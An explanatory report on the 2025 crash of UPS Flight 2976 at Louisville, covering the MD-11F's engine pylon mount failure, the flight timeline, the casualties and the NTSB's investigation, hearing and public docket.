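# The crash of UPS Flight 2976 at Louisville and the NTSB investigation

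## What were the airplane, the flight and the agency that investigates the crash?

On November 4, 2025, at about 5:14 p.m. local time, United Parcel Service (UPS) Flight 2976, a three-engine McDonnell Douglas MD-11F cargo jet bound for Honolulu, crashed seconds after takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The left engine and its pylon, the structure that holds the engine under the wing, broke off as the nose came up for liftoff. The airplane crashed in an industrial area just south of the runway, killing all three pilots and 12 people on the ground.

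The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, at first counted 14 dead and 23 injured. One of the two seriously injured people died 51 days after the crash, according to a footnote in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* of January 2026. That should leave 22 injured survivors, but the board's chairwoman still gave the figure as 23 in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* (Homendy, 2026). The crash is the deadliest accident in the history of UPS's airline, whose two earlier fatal crashes, in 2010 and 2013, each killed two pilots.

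### The airplane

The MD-11 is a widebody jet with one engine under each wing and a third at the base of the tail fin. McDonnell Douglas developed it from the older DC-10, and the MD-11F is the freighter version. Boeing took over responsibility for the design when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997 (Aviation Week, *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues*, 2026). As holder of the design approval, Boeing advises airlines on MD-11 repairs and must report certain structural defects to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

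The airplane was registered as N259UP. Thai Airways International took delivery of it in 1991 and flew it as HS-TME. It was converted to a freighter and then went to UPS in 2006. It had General Electric CF6 engines, one of the two makes available on the MD-11. UPS had 26 MD-11s, which it said made up about 9 percent of its fleet, and also flew Boeing 757s, 767s and 747s and Airbus A300s. N259UP had returned to service only a few weeks before the crash, after a long maintenance visit in San Antonio, Texas.

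By then the airplane was 34 years old and had flown about 92,992 hours and 21,043 flight cycles, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. A flight cycle is one takeoff and landing. The airplane averaged about 4.4 hours per flight, which is typical of a long-haul airplane, and had made fewer takeoffs than a short-haul jet of the same age would have. Airlines schedule many structural inspections by cycles, so an old airplane can still be years away from a particular check.

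### The flight and its crew

Flight 2976 was a domestic cargo flight from UPS's Louisville hub to Honolulu, about eight and a half hours away. WAVE/WKYT's *UPS Flight 2976 ‘flew perfect’ on morning of crash* (2026) reported from the NTSB's hearing that UPS switched to N259UP because another airplane had a fuel leak. A pilot with 25 years at UPS, who had flown N259UP on a Baltimore trip that morning, told investigators that "it flew perfect." Another pilot, who had flown it to Ontario, recalled no unusual vibration on takeoff or in the climb. These accounts are weak evidence about the pylon's condition, since neither a pilot walking around the airplane nor a mechanic at the gate could probably have seen the damage.

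After the crash, some people on the ground said that work on the left engine had delayed the flight by about two hours. AeroInside's *UPS MD11 at Louisville on Nov 4th 2025, burst into flames* reports this claim and the NTSB's response two days after the accident that it knew of no such delay and of no maintenance immediately before departure. The weather does not explain the crash either, since it was daylight, with ten miles of visibility and a 6-knot wind.

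Three pilots were aboard. First Officer Lee Truitt, 45, was the pilot flying, who handles the controls. Truitt had about 9,200 flight hours, but only 994 in the MD-11. Captain Richard Wartenberg, 57, was the pilot monitoring, who watches the instruments, calls out speeds and backs up the pilot flying. Wartenberg had 8,613 hours, 4,918 of them in the MD-11. Dana Diamond, 62, was the relief officer, an extra pilot whom airlines carry on long flights so that the others can rest. Diamond was the most experienced of the three, with about 15,250 hours, including 8,775 in the MD-11.

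### How an engine hangs from the wing

Each wing engine hangs under a pylon, which hangs under the wing. Three connections join the pylon to the wing. The forward mount contains two spherical bearings, one above the other. The thrust link, immediately behind the lower bearing, mainly transfers the engine's thrust to the wing. The aft mount, the one that failed, is at the rear.

The aft mount consists of two fittings bolted together. The top of each fitting is a lug, a thick piece of metal with a round hole through it. The holes in the forward and aft lugs line up and together hold a single spherical bearing, which is a steel ball inside a ring called the race. A forked fitting under the wing, the wing clevis, fits around the lugs, and a bolt runs through the clevis and the ball. Load passes between the wing and the pylon through the clevis, bolt, ball, race and lugs. The ball can turn a little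 inside the race, which lets the joint carry a heavy load while the wing and pylon flex slightly against each other.

The clevis hides the bearing, a problem that comes up repeatedly in the investigation. In *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, a report for the Associated Press, Funk (2026) describes the bearings as so deep inside the structure that problems are hard to spot without removing the engine.

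The other is the pairing of the lugs, which was meant to be fail-safe, or able to lose one member and still hold. Both lugs broke on Flight 2976. Todd Martin of the FAA told the hearing that if one lug broke, the other was supposed to carry limit load, the greatest load that designers expect a part to meet in service.

### Cracks and inspections

The NTSB found both fatigue and overstress in the aft mount's lugs. Fatigue is a crack that grows a little at a time under repeated loads, each too small to break a sound part. Overstress is a break under a single load greater than the remaining metal can bear. Fatigue often leads to overstress, because a growing crack leaves less sound metal, until an ordinary load can break the rest. The two leave different textures on the broken surface, so a laboratory can usually tell how far the fatigue had gone before the final break.

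Because fatigue takes time, inspectors have a chance to find a crack before it becomes dangerous, and the maintenance rules for an airliner rest largely on that chance. Inspections of structure come in three grades:

- In a general visual inspection (GVI), a mechanic looks over an area for obvious damage.
- In a detailed visual inspection (DVI), the mechanic examines one particular part closely, but still by eye.
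- In a special detailed inspection (SDI), technicians use methods that find cracks the eye cannot see. One is eddy current testing, in which an instrument sets up small electric currents in the metal and registers how a crack disturbs them.

Visual checks are cheap and fairly frequent. Operators rarely do special inspections, which can involve disassembly. On N259UP, the special inspection of the aft mount's lugs was not due until 29,200 cycles, about 8,000 more than the airplane had flown.

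Designers classify a part as a principal structural element (PSE) if its failure could be catastrophic. Each PSE gets its own analysis of how damage would grow, and inspections based on that analysis. The lugs were PSEs, but Rohr, which supplied the MD-11's pylons, judged during the airplane's development that the bearing inside them was not.

### What the NTSB does

Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974 and made it independent because its investigators may have to investigate the government's own regulators, as Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* explains. Five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, run the agency. At the end of a major investigation, they vote on the probable cause, the agency's official finding of why the accident happened, and on recommendations meant to prevent another.

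The NTSB does not decide who owes damages to whom. Homendy told the parties at the hearing that the board would not permit questions about fault, outside litigation or legal liability. Victims' families, injured people and local businesses have sued UPS, Boeing, General Electric and others, and the courts handle those cases separately. The NTSB also does not investigate crimes. If a disaster turns out to be a criminal act, local police or the FBI take the lead, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

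A major investigation begins with a go-team, a group of specialists who travel to the site and typically stay for four to ten days. They collect evidence that would otherwise be lost and recover the two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder (FDR) stores measurements from the airplane, and the cockpit voice recorder (CVR) stores cockpit sound.

The NTSB issues a preliminary report about a month after an accident. The report contains only facts, with no analysis or cause, according to *Media Resources*, the agency's guide for journalists. The preliminary report on Flight 2976 came early, on November 20, 2025, and an update followed in January.

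In the next stage, the board compiles the docket, the public file of factual reports, records, interviews and exhibits. In some cases it also gathers facts at an investigative hearing, where witnesses answer questions under oath. NTSB (2026) announced the hearing on this crash for May 19 and 20, 2026, and the agency opened the docket on the first morning. The staff finish their analysis and draft the final report only after the hearing, and the board members debate and vote on the draft in a public meeting.

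The NTSB tries to finish investigations within 12 to 24 months, which would be between November 2026 and November 2027 for this crash. Funk expected the final report in late 2026 or early 2027. The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause, and its members still have to weigh the facts it has published about the broken parts.

### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 employees. Its publication *The Party System* puts its caseload at about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, while the agency's description of its investigative process gives about 1,200. Either way, it cannot keep experts on every airplane and engine, so it admits outside organizations as parties to an investigation for their technical knowledge. The law makes the FAA a party to every aviation investigation, and the NTSB chooses the others.

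For Flight 2976, the NTSB first brought in UPS, Boeing, GE Aerospace (the engine maker), the Independent Pilots Association (the UPS pilots' union) and the airline division of the Teamsters union, which represents the mechanics. It later added the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. For the hearing, the list was Boeing, the FAA, the Teamsters, UPS and ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, a maintenance company.

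The organizations that know most about an accident often have the most to lose from the findings. Boeing, for example, knows the pylon better than anyone at the NTSB and has an interest in what the agency concludes about it. The NTSB's rules address this conflict by limiting who may take part and when. No one in a legal or litigation position may serve on the investigation. Parties work in specialist groups under an NTSB chairman and check the factual reports for accuracy, but they do not take part in the analysis or write the final report. They may submit their own proposed findings, which the NTSB places in the public docket.

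The NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024) also forbids parties from releasing investigative information on their own or suggesting that another party may have helped cause the accident. The rules do not remove the parties' conflict of interest, so readers of their submissions have to allow for it.

### The FAA, and which notices an airline must obey

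The FAA writes and enforces the rules of civil aviation, certifies aircraft and airlines, and runs air traffic control. The NTSB has none of these powers. It can recommend that the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer make changes but cannot require it, and the FAA has rejected some of its recommendations. The FAA's role in this case is awkward because it supplies expertise to the investigators while they examine how it oversaw Boeing and the MD-11.

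Manufacturers and the FAA can warn airlines about a fault in several ways. The mildest is a service letter, which manufacturers typically use for informational updates. The airline's engineers read it and decide whether to act. Manufacturers issue service bulletins and alert service bulletins for notable or potentially critical safety issues, but these are not legally binding by themselves. An airworthiness directive (AD) from the FAA is legally binding, and it can require inspections or repairs or ground an airplane. For example, the emergency directive that the FAA issued four days after the crash "prohibits further flight until the airplane is inspected" by an FAA-approved method.

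Before the crash, Boeing had told operators about fractures of the aft mount's bearing race only by service letter. In the 2011 version, Boeing recommended replacing unserviceable bearings with a redesigned one. The NTSB noted in its January update that Boeing did not prohibit airlines from installing another bearing of the old design.

The FAA learns of faults in two main ways. An operator or repair station can file a service difficulty report (SDR) about a defect it has found. Boeing also runs a process called continued operational safety (COS), in which its staff and the FAA judge whether a problem in service endangers flight. Boeing submits about 4,000 COS reports a year, according to figures in Aviation Week from Brian Knaup, who manages the FAA's COS branch. About half of them count as potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 of those (2.5 to 5 percent) lead to an FAA order called an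 airworthiness directive.

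## What happened between the start of takeoff and the impact?

Flight 2976's recordings ended about 67 seconds after the airplane began its takeoff roll. About the first 40 seconds were routine. The left engine came off at about 5:13:10 p.m., and by 5:13:27 the airplane was crashing south of the runway.

Several overlapping records allow close timing of these events. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the FDR stored about 450 kinds of measurement and the CVR recorded the whole flight. Airport surveillance cameras filmed the takeoff. The airplane also broadcast its position, speed and altitude through a radio system called ADS-B, and the flight-tracking website Flightradar24 gives times from those broadcasts in *UPS MD-11 crashes departing Louisville* (2025). The cockpit sounds in the table come from the NTSB's written transcript, as printed in AVBrief's *NTSB Releases Video of UPS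 MD-11 Engine Separation*. AVBrief took the text from another publication, AviationCircle, so it may contain copying errors, but the times fit the FDR's well.

| Time (24-hour clock) | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| about 17:11 | The tower clears the flight for takeoff | Air traffic control |
| 17:12:24 | The takeoff roll begins | ADS-B |
| 17:12:31 | Engine noise rises to takeoff thrust | CVR |
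| 17:12:41 | A pilot calls 80 knots | CVR |
| 17:12:58 | A pilot calls V1, the last point for deciding to stop | CVR |
| 17:13:02 | A pilot calls for rotation, the raising of the nose | CVR |
| 17:13:05 | A high-pitched ringing begins and lasts to the end | CVR |
| 17:13:09 | A low thump | CVR |
| 17:13:11 | Data from the left engine become unreliable | FDR |
| 17:13:12 | An automatic voice warns of too much bank | CVR |
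| 17:13:22 | A pilot calls for full power | CVR |
| 17:13:24 | Loud thumping | CVR |
| 17:13:27 | Loud crashing begins, and groundspeed is no longer steady | CVR and FDR |
| 17:13:30 | Last flight data and last broadcast position | FDR and ADS-B |
| 17:13:31 | The sound recording ends | CVR |

The NTSB's official accident time, "about 1714," is rounded. AeroInside's summary of the agency's second press briefing puts the last ADS-B message at 17:13:32, two seconds later than Flightradar24 does. Separate clocks often differ by this much, and the difference does not affect the order of events.

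### The takeoff roll

N259UP was the crew's second airplane of the afternoon. The first officer had found a fuel leak on the first during the walkaround, according to AVBrief. When the pilots inspected the replacement, they joked with the maintenance team about "meeting again" so soon (Funk, 2026, *NTSB shares video of engine falling off UPS plane*). The flight pushed back at 5:02 p.m., as WAVE/WKYT reported from the docket, and received takeoff clearance about nine minutes later.

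The pilot monitoring's call at 80 knots is an early check that the instruments agree. V1 is the speed beyond which the crew should continue the takeoff even if an engine fails, because too little runway may remain to stop. V2 is the speed at which the airplane should be able to climb safely with one engine out. The calls on Flight 2976 came in the usual order, with V2 at 17:13:04. Flight data recorder data show that the airplane and all three engines performed normally up to 17:13:11, according to the NTSB's January update.

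The ringing, the first unusual sound on the recording, began seven seconds after V1. By then the nose was already coming up, and pilots are trained to continue the takeoff at that point. The plane had also reached the speed needed to climb on two of its three engines before it lost one.

### The engine comes off

The surveillance video shows the left engine and its pylon separating from the wing shortly after rotation. The engine caught fire as it came off, passed over the fuselage and fell to the ground. NTSB member Todd Inman told reporters three days later that most of the pylon was still attached to the engine. A second fire started where the pylon had joined the wing and burned until the impact.

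The left engine probably separated between the thump at 17:13:09 and the loss of reliable engine data at 17:13:11. Just after 17:13:11, the FDR's fire signal for the left engine changed from "no fire" to "fire." The signals for the other two engines did not change.

The video and both recorders place the engine separation after the call to rotate, when the crew could no longer brake as they could have early in the takeoff roll. Some press accounts put the separation earlier. KSL's *Crew of fatal UPS cargo flight tried to control aircraft before crash*, a Reuters story from the week of the accident, reported that the engine detached as the airplane rolled down the runway, and Funk used similar wording in May 2026.

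### The repeating bell

At a briefing on November 7, Inman said a repeating bell began about 37 seconds after the crew called for takeoff thrust and continued for 25 seconds, until the recording ended. The NTSB reported in its January update that the left engine's data failed about 20 seconds before the end of the flight data. The two figures seem to conflict only if the bell and the data failure began at the same time.

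In the transcript, the ringing starts at 17:13:05, and 25 seconds later is 17:13:30, within a second of the end of the recording. Counting back 37 seconds from the start of the ringing puts the thrust call at 17:12:28, three seconds before the microphones picked up the rising engine noise, which is about right for a spoken call and the engines' response. The engine data failed at 17:13:11, six seconds after the ringing began. Inman's figure is based on the sound and the January update's on the data fault, so both can be correct.

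This assumes that the "bell" reported in November is the "high pitch ringing sound" in the transcript. That is likely because the timing matches, and the transcript printed by AVBrief lists no other bell.

Investigators had still not identified the source of the sound after the hearing in May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026). In November, the NTSB's working theory was that it might be related to fire, according to AeroInside, and a fire alarm would be the obvious explanation for a bell in a burning airplane's cockpit. The later data do not fit that theory well, since the FDR registered no fire in the left engine until about six seconds after the ringing started. The transcript lists the sound's pitch as roughly 6,350 hertz, higher than the top note of a piano, and its loudness as varying. The sound began before the engine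 data failed, so it could be an early sign of the structural failure, but nobody has shown that it was.

### What the pilots did

The transcript labels the two pilots at the controls only by microphone. The speaker on the first microphone makes the speed calls, which are the pilot monitoring's job, so that speaker should be Captain Wartenberg. The other should be First Officer Truitt, who was flying.

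At 17:13:11, about two seconds after the thump, Truitt asked what the problem was. A second later the ground proximity warning system, which alerts crews to dangerous flight near the ground, announced "bank angle." Wartenberg told Truitt to lower the nose three times within about a second. By 17:13:15 the instruction was to pull back. Over the next few seconds Wartenberg told Truitt to hold, to pause and to "freeze it."

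At 17:13:22 Wartenberg said "firewall it," pilots' slang for pushing the throttles as far forward as they go. Truitt answered that it was "all the way in." The FDR recorded an increase in the throttle settings of the two remaining engines shortly after 17:13:11, which suggests that the pilots had begun adding power well before this exchange.

The instructions to lower the nose and then to raise it address different dangers. Lowering the nose helps prevent a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Raising it keeps the airplane away from the ground, as long as the wing can produce enough extra lift. The pilots were so low that they had almost no room to lower the nose, and they needed an undamaged airplane to raise it safely. The transcript includes the instructions but not the control movements that followed, so it cannot be used to determine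 whether a different response would have helped.

Nothing in the transcript shows that the pilots knew the engine had come off the wing. Neither of them mentions an engine, and Truitt's question suggests that they were still trying to work out what had happened. The tower had already handed the flight over to the departure controllers, according to AeroInside, but the crew never called them. In November, Inman said that the crew "engaged in efforts to attempt to control the aircraft," which is consistent with the transcript released six months later.

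### How little time there was

From 17:13:11 until about three seconds before the flight data ended, the airplane moved over the ground at about 184 knots. A knot is one nautical mile, or about 6,076 feet, per hour:

184 × 6,076 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 311 feet per second

The airplane was traveling slightly more than 300 feet every second. It covered about 5,000 feet, a little less than a mile, in the 16 seconds between the loss of the engine data and the first crashing sounds. It covered more than 1,200 feet in the four seconds between Truitt's question and Wartenberg's first instruction to pull back.

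The plane's reported speeds differ little. The highest groundspeed Flightradar24 received was 186 knots, and AeroInside gives 183 and 185 knots for different moments.

### How high the airplane got

Published figures for the airplane's height disagree far more than those for its speed. AeroInside first reported, based on ADS-B data, that the airplane never became airborne, while some reports from the first day gave a height of 175 feet. Many news stories then gave a figure of about 100 feet, based on Inman's briefings. The NTSB's preliminary report later gave a maximum of about 30 feet, based on FDR data.

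These figures come from instruments that measure different things. A radio altimeter measures the distance between the airplane and whatever is beneath it by timing the return of radio waves sent straight down, which is why pilots rely on it near the ground. The altitude in an ADS-B message normally comes from air pressure. Converting it to height above the ground requires correcting for the day's weather and subtracting the elevation of the land below. The messages also usually report altitude in steps of 25 feet, nearly as much as the airplane climbed.

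The NTSB's figures for the airplane's last ADS-B altitude are hard to reconcile with its figure for height above the ground. At the second briefing, the agency gave the last altitude as 475 feet above sea level, and at the third it equated this to about 100 feet above the ground. The preliminary report gives 481 feet above sea level for the last data point, again with 100 feet above the ground. However, AeroInside notes that the end of the runway is 461 feet above sea level, which is only 14 feet below the first altitude and 20 feet below the second. For the 100-foot figure to be right, the ground under the airplane would have to be about 80 feet lower than the end of the runway.

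The radio altitude of about 30 feet is therefore the best figure for the maximum height. It also fits better with the fact that the airplane's landing gear hit the roof of a warehouse at the edge of the airport. A witness in the control tower said that the takeoff speed looked normal but that the airplane never rose above the tower's height of about 200 feet, which is consistent with all the published figures. Another witness saw the airplane stop climbing, lose altitude and roll slightly to the left.

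### The impact

The airplane cleared the blast fence, a barrier beyond the end of the runway that deflects jet exhaust. Its left main landing gear then struck the roof of a UPS Supply Chain Solutions warehouse at the airport's southern edge. Beyond the warehouse, the airplane hit a storage yard and two more buildings, one of them part of a petroleum recycling facility. It broke up in the yard of Grade A Auto Parts, a scrap and used-parts business. Fire consumed most of the airplane. The wreckage stretched about 3,000 feet south-southeast from the warehouse.

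The loud thumping at 17:13:24 may be the landing gear hitting the warehouse roof, although the transcript does not give its source. Groundspeed held steady for about three more seconds, so if this was the first contact, it hardly slowed the airplane. The airplane would have traveled about another 900 feet before the crashing sounds began at 17:13:27.

Early reports put the fuel load for the flight to Honolulu at 38,000 gallons, which would weigh about 115 metric tons. Flightradar24 estimated that the trip needed only about 75 tons, or roughly 25,000 gallons, including reserves. The used motor oil, heavy fuel oil and hydraulic fluid in the recycling company's tanks also burned. The plane was not carrying hazardous cargo.

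### The fire and the search

The fire extended for about half a mile and cut off electricity to an area south of the airport. More than 100 firefighters worked at the site and had nearly contained the fire by 10:30 that night. The airport closed to flights overnight. UPS stopped sorting packages at its Louisville hub and resumed operations the next day.

Local emergency managers ordered everyone within five miles of the airport to stay indoors, and sent the order to mobile phones in the area. They later reduced the radius to one mile, and at 7:30 the next morning to a quarter of a mile around the crash site. The police directed families to a reunification center at the police training academy and asked them not to search the hospitals for relatives, because that could have overwhelmed the staff.

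Finding the victims took days. The airline knew who was on the airplane, but no one had a list of the customers and workers at the businesses on the ground. Families at first reported 15 people missing. On November 6, Mayor Craig Greenberg said that nine of them were still unaccounted for. The industrial nature of the site also complicated the recovery, according to FLYING's *NTSB Briefing Reveals CVR Data in UPS Jet Crash*. Investigators collecting parts of the airplane helped look for places where the missing people might be. On November 8, Greenberg said that searchers believed they had found everyone.

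### The dead and the injured

The official death toll rose as the search went on, from 9 on the morning after the crash to 13 on November 7 and then to 14, the number in the preliminary report. One of the 14, a person on the ground, died of burns two days after the crash, according to WDRB's *New lawsuit in deadly Louisville plane crash accuses UPS, Boeing*. The victims on the ground included a three-year-old girl and her grandfather.

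The fifteenth victim died on December 25. The NTSB's January update still listed only 14 people as fatally injured, probably because the federal rules it uses define a fatal injury as one that causes death within 30 days of the accident. The agency's statistics can therefore count someone who dies later as seriously injured.

The preliminary report counted 23 people injured, 2 seriously and 21 with minor injuries. One of the two seriously injured people died, becoming the fifteenth victim. Homendy later counted 12 dead on the ground and 23 "others" injured, which appears to include that person twice.

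## How did the NTSB investigate, and what did its public docket contain?

A team of 28 from the NTSB traveled to Louisville on November 5, 2025, the day after the crash, during a federal government shutdown. Its members worked without pay, while other staff were on compulsory unpaid leave. In closing remarks at the hearing in May (NTSB, 2026), Homendy said that staff had gone unpaid for weeks and had then worked nights and weekends to keep the investigation on schedule. The shutdown did not visibly delay the preliminary report, which came out 16 days after the crash.

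The team began with perishable evidence. The left engine, its pylon and pieces of fan blade lay on and beside the runway, which the airport reopened on the afternoon of November 6. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, investigators moved the recovered parts to a secure hangar at the airport. They kept the broken left aft mount, with its lugs, bearing and wing clevis, to examine at the agency's Materials Laboratory in Washington. They also kept two fan blade fragments, along with the right wing's aft mount and clevis, which were still attached to each other. The laboratory could compare the right mount and clevis with the broken ones from the left wing.

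NTSB staff downloaded the data from both recorders at the agency's laboratory in Washington. The cockpit voice recorder held 2 hours and 4 minutes of sound. The flight data recorder held about 63 hours of data from 24 flights, so investigators can compare the last takeoff with earlier ones.

### The groups and the parties

Chihoon Shin, the investigator-in-charge, runs the investigation. Under Shin, the NTSB formed ten specialist groups. Four covered the airplane's structure, systems, engines and maintenance. Two others worked on the cockpit voice recorder and the flight data recorder. Another group examined the broken metal, and another studied how the airplane flew. The last two covered hazardous materials and UPS's flight operations, including the human factors in the crew's work.

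An air traffic control specialist collected information in Louisville, but the NTSB did not form an air traffic control group. Investigators probably saw early on that the controllers had little to do with the accident.

This division of labor affects what the public can learn before the final report. The materials group can describe a crack, and the maintenance group can establish when someone last inspected the part. Later analysis addresses whether an inspection should have found the crack.

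Collins Aerospace had joined the original six parties to the investigation by January 14, 2026. The NTSB named five parties for the hearing. It left out GE Aerospace, Collins and the pilots' union, and added the maintenance company, ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace. The NTSB chooses hearing parties separately, for their knowledge of the subjects on the agenda, so an organization not on that list may still be part of the investigation.

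### The releases

NTSB member Todd Inman was the agency's spokesman in Louisville, where it held a press briefing on each of the first three days. It then published its evidence in stages.

| Date | Release | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| November 5, 2025 | First briefing | Confirmation that the left engine had come off; recovery of both recorders |
| November 6 | Second briefing | Download of both recorders; the airplane's last broadcast speed and altitude |
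| November 7 | Third briefing | First account of the cockpit recording, including the repeating bell |
| November 20 | Preliminary report | Fatigue cracks in the lugs; maximum height from the FDR; dates of the last inspections |
| January 14, 2026 | Investigative update | Fatigue cracks in the bearing race; Boeing's 2011 service letter; a plot of the last 30 seconds of flight data |
| May 19 | Docket | Thousands of pages of reports; video of the separation; the cockpit transcript |
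| May 19 and 20 | Hearing | Sworn testimony on maintenance, reporting and design |
| July 1 | Additions to the docket | Further documents, including a submission from UPS |

In November, the NTSB described fatigue in the lugs and listed one similar accident, the 1979 loss of American Airlines Flight 191 at Chicago, in which a DC-10's left engine and pylon also came off during takeoff. In its January update, the NTSB reported that the laboratory had also found fatigue in the bearing race. The bearing appeared to be of a design that Boeing had described to airlines in 2011, after four races had failed on three other airplanes.

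According to the NTSB's update, investigators were reviewing how the inspection described in the 2011 letter was added to Boeing's MD-11 manuals, and what UPS had done with the letter in its maintenance program. They were also reviewing correspondence between Boeing and the FAA from before and after the letter. Four months later, the first day of the hearing covered much the same subjects.

### The hearing

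The parties, the NTSB's technical staff and the board members met on May 12 to settle the issues and the witness list. The hearing itself took place a week later in the agency's boardroom in Washington. The public could attend or watch online, but only board members, investigators, witnesses and parties could take part. The NTSB's *Agenda, Panels & Issue Areas* (2026) divides it into two panels:

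- Fleet Safety Processes, on May 19, followed a defect from discovery to warning. It began with how mechanics report something abnormal and when UPS must tell Boeing and the FAA. It then turned to the COS process, in which Boeing and the FAA judge the danger, and ended with what they tell airlines afterward. The witnesses were Shannon Deckard and David Springer of UPS, Henry Gallegos of ST Engineering, Clint Dickens of the Teamsters, Brian Knaup, Melanie Violette and Danny Wuo of the FAA, and Scott Hirsch and Justin Konopaske of Boeing.
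- Pylon Design Requirements, on May 20, covered Part 25, the FAA's design rules for large airplanes, and how Boeing applied them to the pylon's attachment. It also covered the aircraft systems that run through or near the attachment points, which a departing pylon can damage. The witnesses were Todd Martin and Ken Fairhurst of the FAA and Konopaske and Steve Chisholm of Boeing.

All 12 witnesses came from the five parties, eight of them from the FAA or Boeing, so the parties' conflict of interest applied to the testimony too. The hearing's rules gave some protection against one-sided answers. Witnesses remained under oath until the hearing ended, so the board could recall them if later testimony contradicted theirs. NTSB staff questioned each panel first, followed by the parties and then the board members.

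Each party could ask questions only through its spokesperson, for up to five minutes at a time, with time for about two rounds per topic. Homendy barred cross-examination in the legal sense and questions about liability, but told participants that difficult questions "will be and should be" asked. The short rounds left companies little time to press each other, so the NTSB's staff had to do most of the close questioning.

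Neither panel dealt with how the pilots flew the airplane, and the pilots' union was not a party to the hearing. The final report may still address the subject, since Homendy said it would be "much broader" than the issues covered in May. In the meantime the staff would be in what she called "analysis mode," weighing the evidence and drafting recommendations, aiming to finish by May 2027.

### What the docket contained

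The NTSB's docket, filed under investigation number DCA26MA024, is the largest public collection of evidence on the crash. Skores's CNN report *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* describes thousands of pages of reports, the video of the engine separating, and a transcript and sound analysis of the cockpit voice recording. The docket also included short biographies of the witnesses so that readers could check their qualifications. It stayed open after the hearing for new exhibits and the hearing transcript, which participants had until June 19 to correct. Funk reported that the documents the NTSB posted on July 1 included UPS's account of why it had not required closer bearing inspections.

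The core of any NTSB docket is the specialist groups' factual reports, which describe what the groups found without drawing conclusions about why it happened. The preliminary report likewise records that both lugs broke in two places, near the 2 o'clock and 9 o'clock positions as seen from behind. It does not state which lug broke first, because establishing that takes analysis.

Laboratory reports and photographs give more detail about the broken parts. Aviation Week printed NTSB photographs of the broken lugs and of the bearing race, which had split into two pieces. Fracture surfaces can show where a crack began and how far it spread. Fatigue accounted for about 75 percent of the break in the bearing race. The published results do not give when the crack began or how many flights it took to grow. After the separation, the broken tops of the lugs fell beside the runway, while the bearing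 stayed on the wing and went through the fire. The laboratory still found grease-like material inside the bearing, so some lubricant had reached it at some point, but the amount is hard to judge from what remained after the fire.

Maintenance records list tasks and their dates, including the last lubrication of the pylon's bearings on October 18, 2025, 17 days before the crash. Investigators can learn little from these records about how much of a part the mechanic could see, which matters a great deal for a bearing hidden by the wing clevis.

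Interviews can fill some of these gaps, because investigators can ask people how they did a job and how they understood the instructions. The accounts of the UPS pilots who had recently flown N259UP came from interviews. But people who know that an airplane has crashed may remember their last contact with it differently, and employees may consider how their answers could affect them or their employer. Interviews are most useful when a record or a physical part can confirm what was said.

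The files of UPS, Boeing and the FAA can show what each organization knew and when. NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps* (2026) reported from records released at the hearing that cracks in engine-mounting parts had been found at least 10 times in 15 years, and that regulators had been told of only four. AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* lists earlier bearing race fractures that the NTSB raised at the hearing, with the month and number of flight cycles for each. The actual totals may be higher, because the files leave out any broken bearing that a mechanic replaced without reporting it.

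After the crash, UPS also checked the rest of its fleet for the same damage. Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on three other UPS MD-11Fs, Lee (2026) reported as the hearing opened. Such inspections help investigators judge whether N259UP was an isolated case, although they show only the condition of the surviving airplanes when inspected.

UPS supplied the surveillance video, which is the most direct evidence of the order of events but cannot show the inside of the joint. The flight data recorder gives exact figures for the airplane's movement, but it did not directly measure crack growth in a lug.

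### Why the NTSB may publish a transcript but not the recording

Federal law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit recordings. The ban dates to the 1988 crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, according to NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026). Shortly before takeoff, the pilots joked about the flight attendants' dating habits and about getting the conversation on the recorder in case they crashed. The airplane crashed because the crew had not set the wing flaps and slats, which provide extra lift at low speed. The released audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline, and Congress responded with the ban.

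Homendy gave three reasons for the law in May 2026: privacy, the integrity of investigations, and respect for the victims and their families. The concern about integrity is partly practical, because a CVR records pilots on every flight and they might accept that less readily if a recording of their last minutes could end up on the news. The NTSB therefore restricts access even inside the investigation. Its engineers listen to recordings in soundproofed rooms at headquarters, and a CVR group that includes qualified party members prepares the transcript.

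The audio of the pilots' voices stays private, but section 1114(c) of title 49 of the US Code requires the NTSB to publish the parts of a transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. If the NTSB holds a public hearing, it must publish them at that time. Otherwise, it must publish them once most of the other factual reports are in the docket. This is why the public first read the pilots' words on May 19, more than six months after investigators had heard them. The transcript gives outsiders the evidence they need to check the NTSB's account of the flight.

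A transcript gives words, times and brief descriptions of sounds, but little of the tone or stress in a voice. The group transcribing the recording may also disagree about an unclear word. NTSB transcripts have long carried a warning about these limits. In *Group Chairman’s Factual Report of Investigation*, a CVR report from an earlier accident, Brazy cautions that transcription "is not a precise science" but is the best product of a group effort.

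It is also hard to identify a noise from a written description, so the NTSB sometimes makes a sound spectrum study. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019) treats this as a separate task from transcription. The study produces a spectrogram, an image that plots frequency (pitch) against time and shows loudness by color or brightness. A steady tone appears as a line at its frequency. Investigators can measure the line and compare it with known sounds, such as an alarm or the hum of an engine at a certain speed.

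Investigators did such a study for Flight 2976 to try to identify the unexplained ringing. It included sound from tests on another aircraft, presumably for comparison.

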